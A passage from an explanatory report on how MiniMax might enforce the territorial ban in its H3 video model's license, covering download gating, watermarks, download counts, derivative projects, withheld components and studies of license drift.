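Developers who gate their downloads ask people for their identity rather than their location. For example, visitors to a model page from NVIDIA (2025) see the license and must agree to share their contact information before they can get the files. The developer then has a name and a record that the person accepted the terms. MiniMax would lack this evidence if it sued a company that simply downloaded H3. The developer can also turn people away or refuse them later versions. However, people can give false names, and anyone who gets a copy from an approved user bypasses the gate.

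Such copies of H3 already exist. One mirror on Hugging Face duplicates Comfy's repackaged version of MiniMax's files. It is 385 gigabytes, about twice the size of the original download, presumably because it includes several versions of the network for different machines. If MiniMax restricted downloads from its own page, this mirror would stay open. MiniMax could ask Hugging Face to remove it, but Hugging Face can't remove files from private drives or other companies' servers.

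Watermarks and fingerprints don't prevent downloads. They help a developer recognize its model afterward.

A watermark is a hidden signal in a clip that a detector can find. MiniMax can add one to every clip it makes on its own servers. It has much less control over clips made elsewhere, because people who run a model themselves can leave out the watermarking step. A developer can also train a model to produce the signal as part of the picture. This is more durable, though later fine-tuning may weaken it.

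Even a perfect watermark wouldn't be enough to tell whether showing an H3 clip broke the license. The ban on showing clips doesn't apply to those made through the hosted API, so the watermark would have to differ between the hosted and open-weight versions. It still couldn't show whether a studio had obtained separate permission.

A fingerprint identifies a model rather than a clip. The simplest kind is a short code calculated from a file, which a hosting platform can use to find exact copies. Compressing or fine-tuning the weights changes the code, so investigators have to look for patterns that survive the changes, or give two models the same input and compare the results. The Beijing court in the Douyin case also relied on a comparison between two models. MiniMax could use the same approach to show that a competitor's supposedly new model was H3, but not to show that someone had run H3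 in an excluded market.

To trace a leaked copy to one person, MiniMax would have to give each recipient a slightly different file. It could do that for a few Enterprise customers who receive the undistilled weights. It would be impractical for a public download, where everyone gets the same files and may already have passed them on. MiniMax is not known to have put a watermark or other identifying mark in H3's public weights.

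### 205 million downloads

江 reported that H3 had more than 300 public derivative models when it passed 24 million downloads in late August. At an event for its partners on 6 December, MiniMax reported 205 million downloads and 1,893 derived repositories (project pages for models or files based on H3). According to Bianews' *MiniMax闫俊杰：H3累计下载量破2亿次，近30天约26次/秒* (2026), Yan Junjie, MiniMax's chief executive, said that downloads had grown explosively over the previous two months. They averaged about 26 per second over the latest 30 days.

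That rate comes to about 67 million downloads in a month, a third of the total since August. It is too high for most of them to be complete copies of H3. The full release is about 195 gigabytes, so 26 complete downloads per second would mean sending roughly 5 terabytes every second for a single model.

Most of the downloads were probably partial or repeated. Hugging Face generally counts a download when software requests a small index file, so a program that checks for a newer version each time it starts can add to the count without downloading any weights. A cloud service may also download the model again for each new machine it starts. One busy video company in Singapore could account for thousands of downloads a day. The count also excludes offline copies, such as one a hobbyist made from a friend's drive.

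It is not known whether MiniMax's total covers only its own Hugging Face page or also other websites and other people's versions. MiniMax has not published figures by country, and even those would show where the computers were, not the people using them. They would count a Bangkok studio that rents a server in Virginia as American, and a New York studio that rents one in Singapore as Singaporean. The 205 million total therefore cannot be used to work out how many people in the excluded markets have H3.

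The derived repositories are better evidence that people are working with the model, because somebody had to create each one. Their number grew about sixfold between late August and December, although "derivative models" and "derived repositories" may not mean quite the same thing. Many are probably copies of H3 in another file format rather than models with new abilities. Bianews also reports that more than 100 universities and laboratories around the world have adopted H3 for research, but doesn't name them.

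### Public projects in the excluded markets

Some of the best-known work on H3 comes from people who appear to be based in the excluded markets. The table lists five projects that 江 described in November.

| Project | Apparent base | Work on H3 | Permission from MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfy | United States | Reduced the memory H3 needs, so that it runs on more consumer graphics cards | Official reseller since late August |
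| h3.c, by Salvatore Sanfilippo | Italy | A program for running H3 on Macs | Unknown |
| FastVideo | University of California San Diego | Faster generation and support for more kinds of hardware | Unknown |
| Open-H3-Regenerate-2K | United States | Remakes H3's clips at 2K and 4K | Reported |
| Pika H3 Flex | United States | A derivative model that works in fewer steps | Not confirmed |

"Unknown" means that a project may or may not have had permission. MiniMax doesn't publish a list of its licensees, and its application form reportedly leads to automatic approval. Sanfilippo or the San Diego researchers could have applied in a few minutes without telling anyone. They may also have done some of the work outside the excluded markets. Nothing public shows that any of these projects broke the license.

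Sanfilippo, known online as antirez, created the widely used database Redis. Six days after the release, h3.c could make clips on a Mac from a written prompt or from reference pictures, video and audio, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *h3.c* (2026). But it doesn't include H3's weights, and antirez's instructions in *h3.c* are for users who already have them in a folder.

The license's ban covers the model and its Outputs, and an independently written program that runs the model is arguably neither. Sanfilippo could therefore publish h3.c in Italy without distributing H3 there. But testing or using the program involves running H3, which requires MiniMax's permission in Italy.

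Researchers from Nvidia and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published Open-H3-Regenerate-2K on 28 October, according to 东方财富网's *一周两项开源成果，英伟达、Pika接连“深挖”MiniMaxH3*. The terms of their reported license from MiniMax are not public, so it's unclear who signed it, whether anyone paid, and whether it also covers Americans who download the finished tool.

Pika released H3 Flex a day later. The company trained H3 further so that the model needs only six processing steps, according to gen-ai.news' *Pika-Labs releases Pika-H3-Flex open weights on Hugging Face* (2026). H3 Flex can make a film faster than you can watch it, according to the headline of Spider's Web's *Wygenerujesz film szybciej, niż go obejrzysz. Pika H3 Flex bije rekordy* (2026). The downloadable model produces 480p or 768p video, while Pika sells higher resolutions through its hosted API. MiniMax divides H3 between free weights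 and a paid service in much the same way.

Whether Pika has a license is less certain. 江 writes that "Nvidia and other related projects" involve authorization from MiniMax, and "other" could include Pika, but 江 doesn't say so directly. Pika probably has an agreement, because it publicly released a product with H3's name on it from the United States, and doing that without permission would be a strange risk for a company with investors and customers.

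Even then, Pika's permission may not extend to its users, because the territorial ban also covers derivative models. Unless Pika, an American company, negotiated broader permission, a hobbyist in Chicago who downloads H3 Flex would still need separate permission from MiniMax.

### The parts MiniMax held back

MiniMax kept two parts of H3 on its own servers, and no mirror contains them. Restricting access to those parts might seem a more promising way to enforce the ban than blocking downloads.

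H3-Context-IR is the part of H3 that rewrites prompts. In one example in MiniMax's model card, it turns a picture of a family dinner in Japan into several hundred words about rising steam, a slow change of focus, the clink of bowls and a quiet guitar melody. MiniMax says it left this part out of the download because it depends on several hosted models working in stages. It also screens submissions and may block text, pictures and videos that seem unlawful, pornographic or infringing. MiniMax admits that this screening sometimes blocks acceptable material and misses material it should block.

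H3-Regenerate-2K runs a finished 768p clip back through H3, with the original prompt and reference material, to regenerate it at a higher resolution. H3 can therefore use the reference picture to restore the lettering on a blurred shop sign, which ordinary upscaling software would have to guess.

Neither part enforces the territorial ban, because MiniMax offers its API in the excluded markets too. The model card explains how to generate a clip locally and send it to MiniMax for the 2K step. A customer in Ohio who did this would reveal to MiniMax that they had access to a copy of H3. That wouldn't prove a breach, since the customer might have permission or have made the clip while traveling, but MiniMax would have a good reason to ask. MiniMax is not known to have used the service to look for unlicensed users.

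The 2K part also turned out to be replaceable. It relies mostly on H3, which anyone can download, so other developers had much of what they needed to build their own version. Users had been asking MiniMax to release the 2K part since August, and one discussion on the download page, *H3-Regenerate-2K open weights?*, repeatedly received the reply "Still working on it".

The Nvidia and MIT researchers published their alternative 12 weeks after MiniMax released the weights. MiniMax reportedly licensed that work, so it seems to have accepted losing exclusive control over high-resolution H3 video. This fits its explanation that the 2K part wasn't ready, and would be harder to understand if MiniMax had held the part back mainly to control who used H3.

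H3-Context-IR is still a reason to stay connected to MiniMax, since it is critical to the quality of the result, according to the model card. But a determined user in Ohio can replace it using MiniMax's published instructions and do without the company entirely, losing some convenience or quality.

### Why companies ask first

The user who saw nothing to stop people in the excluded markets from downloading H3 still expected companies to comply with the ban. Companies are likely to be more careful than hobbyists, even if MiniMax never sues anyone.

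An advertising agency in Berlin often has to disclose which AI model it used, while a hobbyist there who makes clips for friends does not. The agency's contract with a carmaker, for example, may require it to promise that it has the necessary rights to everything it delivers, and to cover the carmaker's losses if it doesn't. The carmaker's lawyers may ask which AI tools the agency used and request the licenses. If the agency admits that it ran H3 without permission, it could lose the client. If it lies, the carmaker could bring a claim under their contract, and would have far more money at stake than MiniMax would in a commercial that costs less than a dollar to generate.

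Software companies face similar checks. Investors and buyers commonly ask for a list of a company's outside code and models and review the licenses. A start-up in Seoul that built its main product on unlicensed weights might then have to replace the model or ask MiniMax for permission during the sale. Applying at the start costs much less, particularly if approval is automatic.

According to 江, large businesses may also seek agreements to get custom development, technical support, help with installation and some long-term certainty. A company might sign one for these reasons even if it thought the ban was unenforceable.

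Companies that publish their work also depend on hosting platforms, which can act without a court. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, describe how Hugging Face removed models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023. Its staff publicly cited section 4 of the underlying project's license. Hugging Face published one of the removal requests with parts blacked out, so it's unclear who made it.

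That dispute was not about territorial terms, but it shows that a host may enforce a license that no court has examined. If MiniMax objected to Pika H3 Flex, Hugging Face could take the page down, and Pika would lose its main way of distributing the model. Hugging Face could not enforce the license this way against the Berlin hobbyist, who has no page to take down. MiniMax is not known to have asked Hugging Face to remove any copy of H3.

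The known examples are skewed toward companies that cooperate. Comfy and Nvidia are visible partly because they worked with MiniMax. A small agency in Ohio that used H3 quietly would not appear in any news report, so the public record can't show what proportion of companies ask for permission.

### How license terms get lost

People can also break the ban without knowing about it. Someone who finds H3 inside another program may see only that program's license.

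Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this problem, which they called license drift, in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. They collected records of about 1.6 million models on Hugging Face and selected the 9,112 with more than 20 likes. They then searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for Python files that named one of these models. To exclude files that only mentioned a model in a comment, they checked whether the code loaded it. This left about 136,000 projects using 6,999 models, and they compared each project's license with the licenses of the models it used.

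The paper found license conflicts in 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project. Most involved licenses written specifically for AI models, which often restrict how people may use the models. Only 0.4% of the projects that used models with these licenses kept a license of that type. Nearly all the others had a permissive license, such as MIT, that imposes very few conditions. Licenses that require people to share their changes on the same terms were kept much more often, in 25.3% of cases.

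The 35.5% figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. The rate was 1.1% under compatibility rules from an earlier study and 3.2% under rules from an EU licensing tool. Jewitt and colleagues argue that the older rules don't cover obligations found only in AI licenses, especially the duty to pass on the original terms. That is a good reason to use newer rules, but it doesn't show that a third of the links were illegal, because programmers can release their own code under the MIT license while users download the model separately under the model's license. For instance, the code in h3.c doesn't need H3's license merely because it can run H3.

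The low retention rate is more relevant here because someone who read only a project's license would usually learn nothing about the restrictions on the model the project uses, whether or not the project broke any rule.

Developers often neglect even easy conditions, such as the MIT license's requirement to include its text and the copyright notice. A second audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), examined 4,077 models labeled with MIT or similar licenses and found that 95.8% did not include the full license text. Of the applications built on models that had both the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% kept the notice.

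H3's license requires considerably more, including that app makers impose the ban on their own customers. Developers who don't copy a short text file into their project seem unlikely to add the ban to their terms of service. However, both audits used data collected before H3 existed, and developers may give more attention to a license that made the news than to a routine one.

Licenses also change when people make new models from old ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family relationships among about two million models on Hugging Face. When a derivative model's license differed from its parent's, the change tended to be from a restrictive license, such as Llama's or Google's Gemma license, to a more open one. The study suggests that developers feel more pressure to be open than fear of being sued. But putting an MIT label on a fine-tuned version of H3 doesn't remove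 MiniMax's conditions. A programmer in Munich who trusted the label could run the model in good faith without MiniMax's permission.

Some people who share H3 have kept its terms attached. The 385-gigabyte mirror still has the H3 license label, although Hugging Face may have copied it automatically. A compressed version, pipenetwork's *MiniMax-H3-MLX-4bit*, includes a credit to MiniMax H3 and a notice that the files are modified. Two examples out of nearly 2,000 derived repositories don't show what is typical. People who see a credit to MiniMax also won't learn from it about the excluded countries unless they read the license.

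Llama would be the best comparison, since Meta both withheld permission from Europeans and blocked their downloads. If many Europeans used the image-reading models anyway, that would suggest a block adds little to a license. But these studies didn't record where the developers lived, and there are no known public figures for how many people in the EU use the restricted Llama models.
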